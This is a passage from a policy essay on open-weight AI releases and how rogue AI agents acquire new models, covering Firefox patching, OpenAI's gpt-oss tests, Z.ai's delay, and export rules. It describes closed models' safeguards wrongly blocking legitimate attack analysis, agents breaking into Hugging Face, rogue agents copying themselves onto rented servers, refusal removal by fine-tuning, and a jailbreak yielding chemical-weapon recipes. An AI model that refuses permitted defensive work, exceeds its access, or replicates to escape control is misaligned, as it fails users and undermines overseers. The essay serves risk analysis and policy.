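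Software companies can shorten the patch gap. Firefox has followed a faster release cycle since September, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). Ament and colleagues say that Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates, but GLM-5.3 succeeded against Firefox versions from the faster cycle. Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, writes that Mozilla therefore also plans to stagger some fixes, so that it less often exposes clues to flaws in different layers of protection at the same time. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

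### What early access has achieved

Firefox is also the best-documented case of defenders using a closed model first. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April 2026. Some were very old, including a 20-year-old flaw listed in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

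Mozilla concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Attackers have relied on finding the occasional flaw that automated tools miss, but Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that people can discover but Mythos Preview can't. If defenders can find all such flaws cheaply, it is no longer worthwhile for an attacker to spend months searching for one.

By October, Firefox had not reached that point. Six months after the search with Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 found an unpublished flaw that either the search had missed or newer code had introduced. Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them rated high severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. The total is a poor measure of progress because Mozilla now separately lists many bugs that it used to group together.

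OpenAI reported 41 of those 167 flaws. It runs a defensive programme called Daybreak, but these reports may have depended little on restricted access. Its Codex Security agent accounted for 34 of the 41, and OpenAI had offered that agent to paying ChatGPT customers since March.

Across all its partners, Project Glasswing has found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Users aren't protected from a flaw until they have the fix, and few software makers can assign as many people to fixing flaws as Mozilla did. This can create a backlog. Z.ai, for example, claimed to have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, but had publicly disclosed only 53 when it announced GLM-5.3 in August, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It was still notifying the projects about the rest.

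Most defenders had no early access to Mythos Preview. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave access only to "a limited group of critical industry partners". The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this approach and argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. People without early access still benefit when a partner fixes software they use, as every Firefox user did. But they get no help with software that no partner examined, or with their own websites and networks.

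The large counts may also overstate the value of early access. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos. A small team behind on ordinary updates would have gained more from installing them than from a list of new flaws.

### Defenders who use open models

Open models also help people defend against rogue agents. Hugging Face needed to analyze the attackers' code after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, wrongly flagged this analysis as an attempted attack and blocked it, CBS News reports. Hugging Face used open models instead, including GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

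The non-profit SaferAI found the same difference in its tests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark. A model that never refuses is useful to investigators as well as criminals. Axios reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

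Developers of closed models could fix much of this by relaxing safeguards for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive in June 2026. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, and it may lose access to a closed model at short notice. That same month, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide after Washington decided to block foreign access to it, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. A company that has downloaded an open model can keep using it, and can examine stolen passwords or customer records without sending them to anyone.

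Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. More than 70 companies made a similar case for open models in a July letter. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is more convincing about companies that protect many customers at once, such as browser makers and cloud providers. Papadatos's objection applies to everyone who has to install and run their own defences, who are also the most likely to waste the time the lag gives them to prepare.

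### Harms that patching cannot reduce

Even perfect patching would leave rogue agents other ways to do harm. Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, and that private AI agents could help with many of the tasks involved. An agent with a stolen password can log in to a fully updated system. Companies can defend against this by changing old passwords and requiring a second proof of identity, neither of which requires early access to a closed model.

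Software updates can't stop fraud such as the fake payment requests in METR's scenario. A targeted company still benefits from having a better model than the agent's, because it can use that model to screen its email. Its bank can also look for unusual payments. The company can require staff to phone a supplier on a known number before changing any payment details, which works however well the agent writes, provided staff follow the rule.

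Persuasion is harder to defend against. When an agent talks privately to a lonely person or a voter, there may be no filter or bank between them, and a better closed model elsewhere doesn't make that person harder to persuade. The agent's absolute capability therefore matters more. Defenders could use the preparation window to warn people, but nobody has measured how long warnings take to work, the way Xiao and colleagues did for software updates.

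The security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K2.6 and got it to produce recipes for chemical weapons, CBS News reports. That doesn't show that the recipes would work or that a novice could follow them. But if an open model's instructions do work, defenders would have to use the months before its release to restrict ingredients, watch for suspicious purchases and prepare hospitals.

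## How developers decide whether to publish weights

A developer can publish a model's weights as soon as training ends, as Meta did with Llama 2, or after a delay. It can also remove a dangerous skill before publishing, publish only a smaller model, or withhold the weights. A two-week delay postpones a rogue population's upgrade by two weeks. A model made worse at hacking is still a useful upgrade for an agent that earns money by programming. A smaller model is usually less capable than the developer's best one, but agents can run it on cheaper machines. Withholding the weights keeps the model from the agents, though another developer may soon publish one that is just as good.

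Developers often combine these options. In 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer but kept Muse Spark closed. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b but kept o3, a more capable model, closed. OpenAI also described in detail how it tested gpt-oss before deciding whether to release it.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Developers of open models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI point out that attackers can retrain a published model, so its refusals are a poor guide to the harm it could do. They retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker had expert knowledge and at least a million dollars'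 worth of GPU time, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

They first trained the model to stop refusing, using an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell close to zero, and with a little tuning, it remained as good at general science questions as before.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web and answer questions from specialist datasets. Early versions were weakest at correcting laboratory procedures, so the researchers had o3 insert errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of obscure practical knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On 108 questions about faulty procedures, every model OpenAI tested scored below the 42% median for scientists with doctorates.

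The hacking training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up too early, which are problems that have little to do with hacking.

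Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model was below High in both areas. OpenAI also concluded that publishing gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and released the model on 5 August.

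Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's recommendations, but METR counts eight and regards the ninth, a request for clear criteria for the High level, as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them.

So nobody outside OpenAI can check how close gpt-oss came to High. The missing thresholds matter because o3, the model OpenAI mainly compared it with, was itself near the limit. o3 had beaten experts on every biology test except the one on faulty procedures, three of the four in total. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could only suggest changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

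### The marginal-risk test

OpenAI's question about advancing what open models can do is a marginal-risk test. It asks how much more harm people could do with the new model than with the ones they already have. Let c be the new model's score on a dangerous skill after malicious fine-tuning, b the best score of any open model already published, and ε the largest increase the developer will accept. The model passes if

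c − b ≤ ε

An absolute test instead sets a dangerous capability level, D. The model passes if its capability, c, is below D, regardless of what other models are available. OpenAI applied both tests to gpt-oss, using its "High" capability level as the absolute limit.

A good argument for the marginal test is that if an equally capable open model is already available, withholding a new one denies attackers almost nothing and deprives honest users of a useful model. Rogue agents would already be running the older model, so the new release would not make them more capable.

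Small increases can add up when developers apply the test repeatedly. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so b can rise by as much as nε over n releases even though every model passes. Four open models set records on Epoch's index between December 2025 and April 2026, and each beat the previous record by less than two points. A developer that accepted increases of up to two points would have published all four, which together raised the record by 5.8 points. Epoch's index measures general capability, but scores for a dangerous skill could rise in the same way. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

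A competitor's release can make a model look safer to publish even though the model itself hasn't changed. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran its own tests and found the retrained gpt-oss three to five points ahead of R1-0528 with web search. After SecureBio had finished, but while OpenAI was still testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its comparison and found them good enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

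OpenAI did not retrain the rival models, so their worst-case scores were probably higher than the ones it measured. The comparison was cautious in this respect, because it probably overstated the increase in risk.

The comparison also left out hardware. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 61 GiB and fit on a single 80 GB processor, while Kimi K2 needs about a terabyte. Rogue agents whose machines had one such processor each could not have run K2, so their baseline was lower than the one OpenAI used. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at test scores and that ease of running a model could also affect the risk. To judge the risk from rogue agents, a developer would have to compare its model with the best earlier model that runs on the same hardware.

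### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. According to Z.ai's model card, the model's hacking skill had "developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai set out to make the model better at finding software flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. The two skills are hard to separate in training. For example, on CyberGym, a model confirms it has found a flaw by making the program fail, which is often the first step towards an attack.

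During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments, Axios reports. The company also added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while allowing legitimate security tests, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Ding and Anderson add that Z.ai alerted organisations to flaws in their systems. Z.ai announced the release of the weights on 28 August and said it had used the extra two weeks for a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to ITHome's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026).

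Z.ai's model card gives no results from that evaluation. It also doesn't name the partners, describe their tests or state what finding would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights. The card repeats the hacking scores Z.ai gave on 14 August, so they can't show whether the added safeguards changed anything. KIberblick concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

The exploits that GLM-5.3 later built for Chrome and Firefox suggest that it kept most of its offensive skill. Z.ai may have focused on refusals, which would do little once people had the weights. In August, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

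Two weeks also gave defenders little time. Software companies often take longer than that to ship a fix. When Z.ai announced the model, it was still notifying most of the projects in which it had found flaws.

Even so, the delay was a change for Z.ai. It published GLM-5.2 in June without releasing a safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that SaferAI set it, and CAISI found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US models it was compared with. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI governance organisation Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying weights.

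### Publishing a model with less offensive skill

Tencent tried to limit what its Hy4 models learned about hacking. It released Hy4, a family of models with 770 billion parameters, on 4 November 2026. Sunil and Baptista report in Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent trained the models to identify and fix software flaws but left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems, and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code.

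This has a downside for defenders. Investigators reverse engineer malware to find out what it does, and companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do. A defender who wanted help with either task would probably do better with GLM-5.3.

Tencent's own security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign that it posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. The company also said the model could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. It promised to publish a report on its safety tests along with the weights. Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4* reported that Tencent planned to release the weights within days.

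Hy4 may have picked up more offensive skill than Tencent wanted. Tencent kept the training on finding flaws, and when Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, the model also became much better at attacks. However, Z.ai may have used material that Tencent excluded, so the same may not have happened with Hy4.

Moonshot reduced the offensive skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, but public accounts give few details of how.

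Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well. He added that no existing method completely eliminates a model's risk.

### Safety reasons and commercial ones

A developer can have both safety and commercial reasons for the same decision. Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 through subscriptions and its own paid service from the day it announced the model, so it had no competition from other hosts for two weeks. Z.ai needed the money. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told reporters that the company was on "a completely unsustainable commercial footing".

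When a developer cites safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights, a skeptic can check whether its paying customers face the same limits. Z.ai's customers did, at least in part, because the company reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. This is some evidence that safety was a real reason for the delay, since Z.ai would not have needed to restrict its customers if it had only wanted to protect its sales.

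The licence for the weights is harder to interpret. Companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. A review could ensure that a large cloud company watches for misuse, but it also gives Z.ai power over its biggest potential competitors. Criminals and rogue agents would ignore the licence, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such condition.

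Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson, who quote no explanation from the company. They group the decision with Tencent's and Moonshot's as part of a shift towards less offensive capability. The shift followed a Chinese government proposal to restrict exports of AI tools that can carry out serious attacks, and Alibaba may have been preparing for such rules. It may also have had a commercial motive, because it runs a large cloud business and customers who can't download its best model may rent access to it. Without a statement from Alibaba, the decision is weak evidence that the company considered the model dangerous.

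Withheld weights are equally unavailable to a rogue agent whether the developer withheld them for profit or for safety, but the motive helps predict what the developer will do next. A company that withholds weights to protect its income may publish them when a competitor's open model starts taking its customers, even if the model has become more dangerous in the meantime.

### Does removed capability stay removed?

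Developers can make a model less dangerous by teaching it to refuse harmful requests or by preventing it from learning dangerous skills. OpenAI confirmed in an experiment with gpt-oss that refusals are easy to remove. It may be harder to restore a missing skill, because someone has to train the model in it.

The gpt-oss tests include a rough check of whether leaving out training data works. OpenAI had filtered out harmful text and halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that did about as well on general tests but had not had its biology data halved. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had no substantial effect. They suggest that adding biology data back may not quickly help attackers much either, but they didn't test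 this. They say that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out could make the model more capable than their fine-tuning did.

More thorough filtering seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training had withstood. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

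The filtered models' resistance to 300 million tokens of retraining is a strong result, but the attack was cheap. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so the retraining would take one H100 about nine hours at 40% of its top speed and cost less than $20 at two dollars an hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study had at least a million dollars. A larger model would cost more to retrain, but the experiment doesn't show how long filtered models would resist an attacker with that much money.

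The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' study could still use dangerous information that appeared in their prompts. An agent with web access can look up much of what its model never learned. In OpenAI's biology tests, most of the improvement from malicious fine-tuning came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Filtering therefore protects best when a model has no internet access, but a rogue agent would nearly always have it.

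In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that methods designed to make safeguards survive fine-tuning are very difficult to evaluate, and that tests can easily make them look more durable than they are. This is another reason to be careful with claims that a safeguard is durable.

Hacking skill may be harder to remove from a model than knowledge of pathogens. A biological threat depends partly on specific facts that a developer can keep out of the training data, but an exploit depends largely on understanding how programs work, which any good coding model has to learn. The gpt-oss failures also suggest that hacking skill is hard to remove, because the model mostly lacked persistence and skill with tools, and developers are trying to improve both for ordinary customers. Someone with Hy4's weights could also train the model on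 the material Tencent left out, much as Z.ai made GLM-5.2 far better at hacking through post-training alone.

A rogue agent wouldn't have to pay for that training. Once one person has restored a skill and uploaded the result, any agent can download it, just as it can download a model without refusals. The agent would still be upgrading passively, first to the developer's original release and then to a stranger's modified version. Removing a skill therefore delays rogue agents by the time it takes the most capable person willing to restore it to do so, plus the time the agents take to adopt the modified version.

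### Autonomous replication in developers' policies

No developer cited a model's ability to copy itself or survive on its own as a reason for these decisions. According to Air and colleagues, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic still uses autonomous replication as a threshold in its safety policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, hacking and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues didn't try to increase gpt-oss's capacity for self-improvement because they considered the model far from the framework's High level.

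Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models also leaves out loss of control. Reuters describes the limits Chinese companies placed on their models as an effort to prevent loss of control, but the Tencent statement it quotes mentions only "advanced cyber and biological capabilities".

Existing policies could still catch some models that replicate, because an agent that hijacks machines needs to be good at hacking. They are less likely to catch one that rents a server, pays the bill and installs a copy of itself, since none of those steps requires an attack.

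Developers could test for replication before they publish, since a successful run in Air and colleagues' experiment took at most an hour. If Alibaba had run this test before publishing Qwen3.6-27B, it would have seen a large increase in what an agent with one processor could do, even though much bigger open models were already available.

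## Arguments and rules for restricting open releases

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to publish weights. In 2026 the Chinese and US governments considered limiting that choice, and AI companies disagreed about whether governments should.

### The case for openness

In July 2026 AI companies feared that the US government would ban Chinese models. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided opposing a ban outright at a meeting with journalists on 23 July, but said that "having more models is a good thing". The next day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

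Nvidia and Microsoft led the group behind the letter, according to Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent US limits on open models. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic isn't on the list.

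The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are about as capable. Hugging Face's reliance on open models after the July attack supports this argument. Vetted access to closed models would meet some of the same need, so open weights matter most to defenders whom no developer would think to vet in advance.

The signatories point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If everyone depends on a few such models, one failure affects many people. Researchers can examine an open model, find its faults and develop safeguards. The signatories compare this with open-source software, where many people can find and fix flaws.

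The comparison with open-source software is only partly right, because people who use that software usually want security fixes, while rogue agents and people who misuse a model have reason to ignore them. Scrutiny of open models has still produced useful knowledge about rogue agents. Air and colleagues could study how a model copies its own weights only because Alibaba had published those weights.

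The signatories write that open models lower prices, create competition among chip makers and cloud companies as well as model developers, and let customers keep control of their data. These benefits have little to do with safety, but they are much of what people would lose under a restriction. Many of the signatories sell the chips, servers and services that people use to run open models.

Microsoft and the other signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want safeguards tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and oppose premature restrictions. Waiting for demonstrated harm is the weakest part of their case where rogue agents are concerned, because by the time an open model has done serious harm, the agents will already have it, and a new rule can only keep later models from them.

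Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open models aren't inherently less secure than closed ones, and that US rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. A rogue agent can use a Chinese model as easily as an American one, so this is a good objection to limits that apply only to American developers.

### The case for limits

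Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open releases but favours targeted controls, and its tests of GLM-5.3 help explain why it wants them. The model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, so when one developer withholds a model, people can still get similar capabilities if another developer publishes its own.

SaferAI responds to the defence argument by saying that attackers adapt faster than a hospital can. The same would apply to rogue agents, which would not have to wait for budget approval or keep old equipment running.

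The letter's signatories say that prohibiting open weights is the wrong response, and Anthropic doesn't propose to prohibit them, so the two camps are closer than they look. A targeted rule might require outside tests before a developer publishes a model that is unusually good at building exploits, and let the government delay the release if the results are bad. Such a rule wouldn't affect most open models, so much of the competition argument wouldn't apply to it.

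Supporters of open releases can answer that such a rule would be hard to keep narrow. Hacking skill grows out of ordinary programming skill, so a limit that covers only one or two models this year could cover every good coding model in two years. Regulators could raise the limit as defences improve, but they would have to know how good the defences were. Closed developers would also have a commercial interest in keeping the limit low.

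### China's draft export rules

China has the most detailed proposal, and its developers publish most of the best open models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies could not export prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones.

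The entry that matters most for open models covers the core technology of large models, including their weights. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that a model falls under it by meeting any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

The ranking condition is the vaguest. It refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industry platforms. The measures include overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and how often people use the model. The ministries don't name a ranking, and rankings often differ. A model could qualify by doing well on one narrow measure.

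Under the planned rules described in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a company would also need a licence to export a model trained on "important data" and offered as a service. China's internet regulator broadly defines "important data" as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The company could not export a model trained on "core data", a more sensitive category.

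The Straits Times describes the data and size conditions as if a model had to meet both, but two law firms list them as separate grounds for control, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (Akin, 2026) and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026). According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model is exempt from the data condition if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data and its developer meets several other requirements, such as making sure the model doesn't reproduce the data. The exemption doesn't cover the conditions on size, computation and rank, so the law firms' reading is more likely to be right. Under that reading, a very large model would need a licence even if its developer had used no important data.

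The draft would restrict open releases much less than these conditions suggest. Technology that is already public would be exempt. For a new open release, China's commerce ministry promises an "automatic licence", which would let the developer go ahead almost as soon as it files the paperwork. The ministry would still have a procedure for examining some applications more closely, which it could decide to use later.

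A developer that only sells access to a model through an app or a programming interface would not need a licence. If automatic licences turned out slow, the rules would favour closed models over open ones.

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the new list is final, exporters have to register before they export any technology on it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is meant to show the government what companies are exporting and isn't a licence. ChinaTalk found no precedent for the requirement in earlier revisions of the list. The registration form covers exports made without a contract. This may refer to open releases, since a developer that publishes weights has no contract with the people who download them.

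Registration doesn't seem to have delayed anyone much. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports, citing a social media account of China's state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases by 22 October, six days after the announcement. A state broadcaster has reasons to make registration look easy, but Moonshot also released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro around the start of November.

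The consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries don't appear to have issued a final list in the following weeks, which would leave the registration requirement in force and the licensing rules undecided. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that this leaves Indian businesses that rely on DeepSeek or Alibaba models unsure about future releases. ChinaTalk points out that the wait gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rules are final. If they do, rogue agents will get some upgrades earlier than they would have without the draft.

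### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 under the draft

Both models were public before October, so the draft would exempt them. They still show which kinds of model it would catch.

| Condition | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Met, with 2.8 trillion | Not met, with 753 billion |
| At least 10^26 training calculations | Not met | Not met |
| World top ten | Probably met | Possibly met |
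| Trained on important data | Unknown | Unknown |

No Chinese model had met the condition on training calculations by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the most heavily trained ones used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the limit. Mixture-of-experts models are especially unlikely to reach it because they use only some of their parameters for each token, and training takes about six calculations per token for each of these active parameters. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the limit, about ten times the 15.5 trillion it used for Kimi K2.

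The limit of two trillion parameters is easier to reach but also easier to avoid. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times, and these would need a licence. A developer could avoid this requirement by building a model just under the limit.

Kimi K3 probably meets the ranking condition because it came first on several public benchmarks of long-running agents. GLM-5.3's case is less clear because Z.ai itself ran the tests in which it beat leading American models on CyberGym. Akin notes that a model's rank counts at the time of export, so a developer could also wait until newer models had pushed its own out of the top ten. Rogue agents would then get the model later, when it was further behind the frontier.

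The draft also restricts AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities if it reaches certain benchmarks. GLM-5.3 might need a licence under this entry too, because Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities, but that depends on whether the final wording covers general models that are good at the task.

If China decided which models need a licence by parameter count, it would require one for Kimi K3 but not for GLM-5.3, which is more useful to most rogue agents. GLM-5.3 runs on cheaper hardware and is better at building exploits, at least in Z.ai's tests. A rule meant to limit rogue agents would have to be based on what a model can do on the hardware they are likely to have.

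The parameter limit makes more sense as protection for Chinese technology. ChinaTalk reads the entry on large models as mainly about intellectual property and the entries on hacking as mainly about state security. The ministry itself gives safety as a reason. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the ministry's concern that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could obtain AI that writes and modifies malicious code.

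That is a concern about people misusing AI. The ministry also wants AI to remain under human control, and its full statement calls for countries to work together on the risk of losing that control. But the conditions for large models include no test of whether a model can copy itself or keep itself running. The closest entries cover agents that plan tasks, use tools and cooperate with other agents, and the exemption for published technology applies to those entries too.

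### Limits on what the United States can do

The strictest US measure of 2026 applied to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department had treated using a model on its developer's servers as an export, but China's commerce ministry says such use is not an export.

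The same approach wouldn't work on an open model after its release, because the developer can no longer switch it off. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is just before publication.

US export law makes that difficult. The regulations generally don't apply to "published" technology or software, which anyone can get without restriction. Weights on a public hub fit this description. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, the figure China later chose, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the controls that May.

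The export rules exclude published material, but the government could write an exception for dangerous models, as it has for gun files. Since 2020 the rules have covered ready-to-use files for 3D-printing guns, even when someone has already posted them online. People have gone on sharing those files, though, which shows the limits of such a rule.

A licence requirement could also violate the right to free speech. US courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement to get a licence before publishing encryption software. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the requirement was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals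 court ruled in 2000 that the constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Weights may get less protection than source code. Programmers write code and read each other's, but nobody can read ideas in the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. The government could argue that publishing weights is more like distributing a machine than publishing a book. A developer could reply that researchers study weights and learn from them. Even if a court sided with the developer, it might allow a narrow restriction that prevented a serious danger. A rule based on tests of a specific dangerous skill would be easier to defend on that ground than one based on parameter count.

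None of this would let the United States stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. The government could forbid American companies to host Chinese models, which would affect agents that pay an American host for access. But an agent with its own copy could keep running it and download new releases from a hub in another country. The White House's framework for testing advanced models also leaves out Chinese open-weight models, though CAISI has tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

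### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from giving regulators and business customers technical documentation for a model if they publish its weights under a free and open licence. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

That is a tenth of the Chinese figure. Epoch estimates that the most heavily trained Chinese models exceed it, although none reaches the limit in China's draft. Developers who offered these models in the EU would have to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents, but they could still publish the weights.

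The Act is also the only one of these measures that mentions self-replication. Its preamble lists models "making copies of themselves" among the systemic risks that developers should consider, alongside misuse such as help with weapons and hacking. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers also includes loss of control among its risks.

If a model turns out to be too dangerous, the European Commission can require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. That could end nearly all use of a closed model in Europe, but it would not affect copies of an open model that people or rogue agents had already downloaded.

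## How far a moratorium would hold rogue agents down

The rules that governments considered in 2026 would still allow most open releases. A release moratorium, an agreed or imposed stop to publishing the weights of new models above some level of capability, would be much stricter. Its effect on rogue agents would depend on how fast closed models improve, what people can do with the weights they already have, and which developers take part.

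### Stopping, delaying and removing

A rogue population with ample hardware is about as capable as the best open model it has had time to adopt. A moratorium stops that level from rising. A fixed delay, such as the two weeks for which Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, lets it rise at the same speed but later. If developers remove a skill from new models before publishing them, the agents' general level keeps rising, but the agents end up worse at that skill than they would have been. They don't become worse at it than they are today, because they can keep using an older model for it.

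The table's figures come from simple arithmetic on Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points in early 2026 and the frontier's rise of 14 points a year in Epoch's September data. The calculation assumes that open models would otherwise rise as fast as closed ones, and that hacking skill rises as fast as general capability.

| Measure, kept up for a year | Rise in the best open model | Gap at the end of the year |
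|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 14 points | 8 points |
| Two-week delay for every release | 13.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Three-month delay for every release | 10.5 points | 11.5 points |
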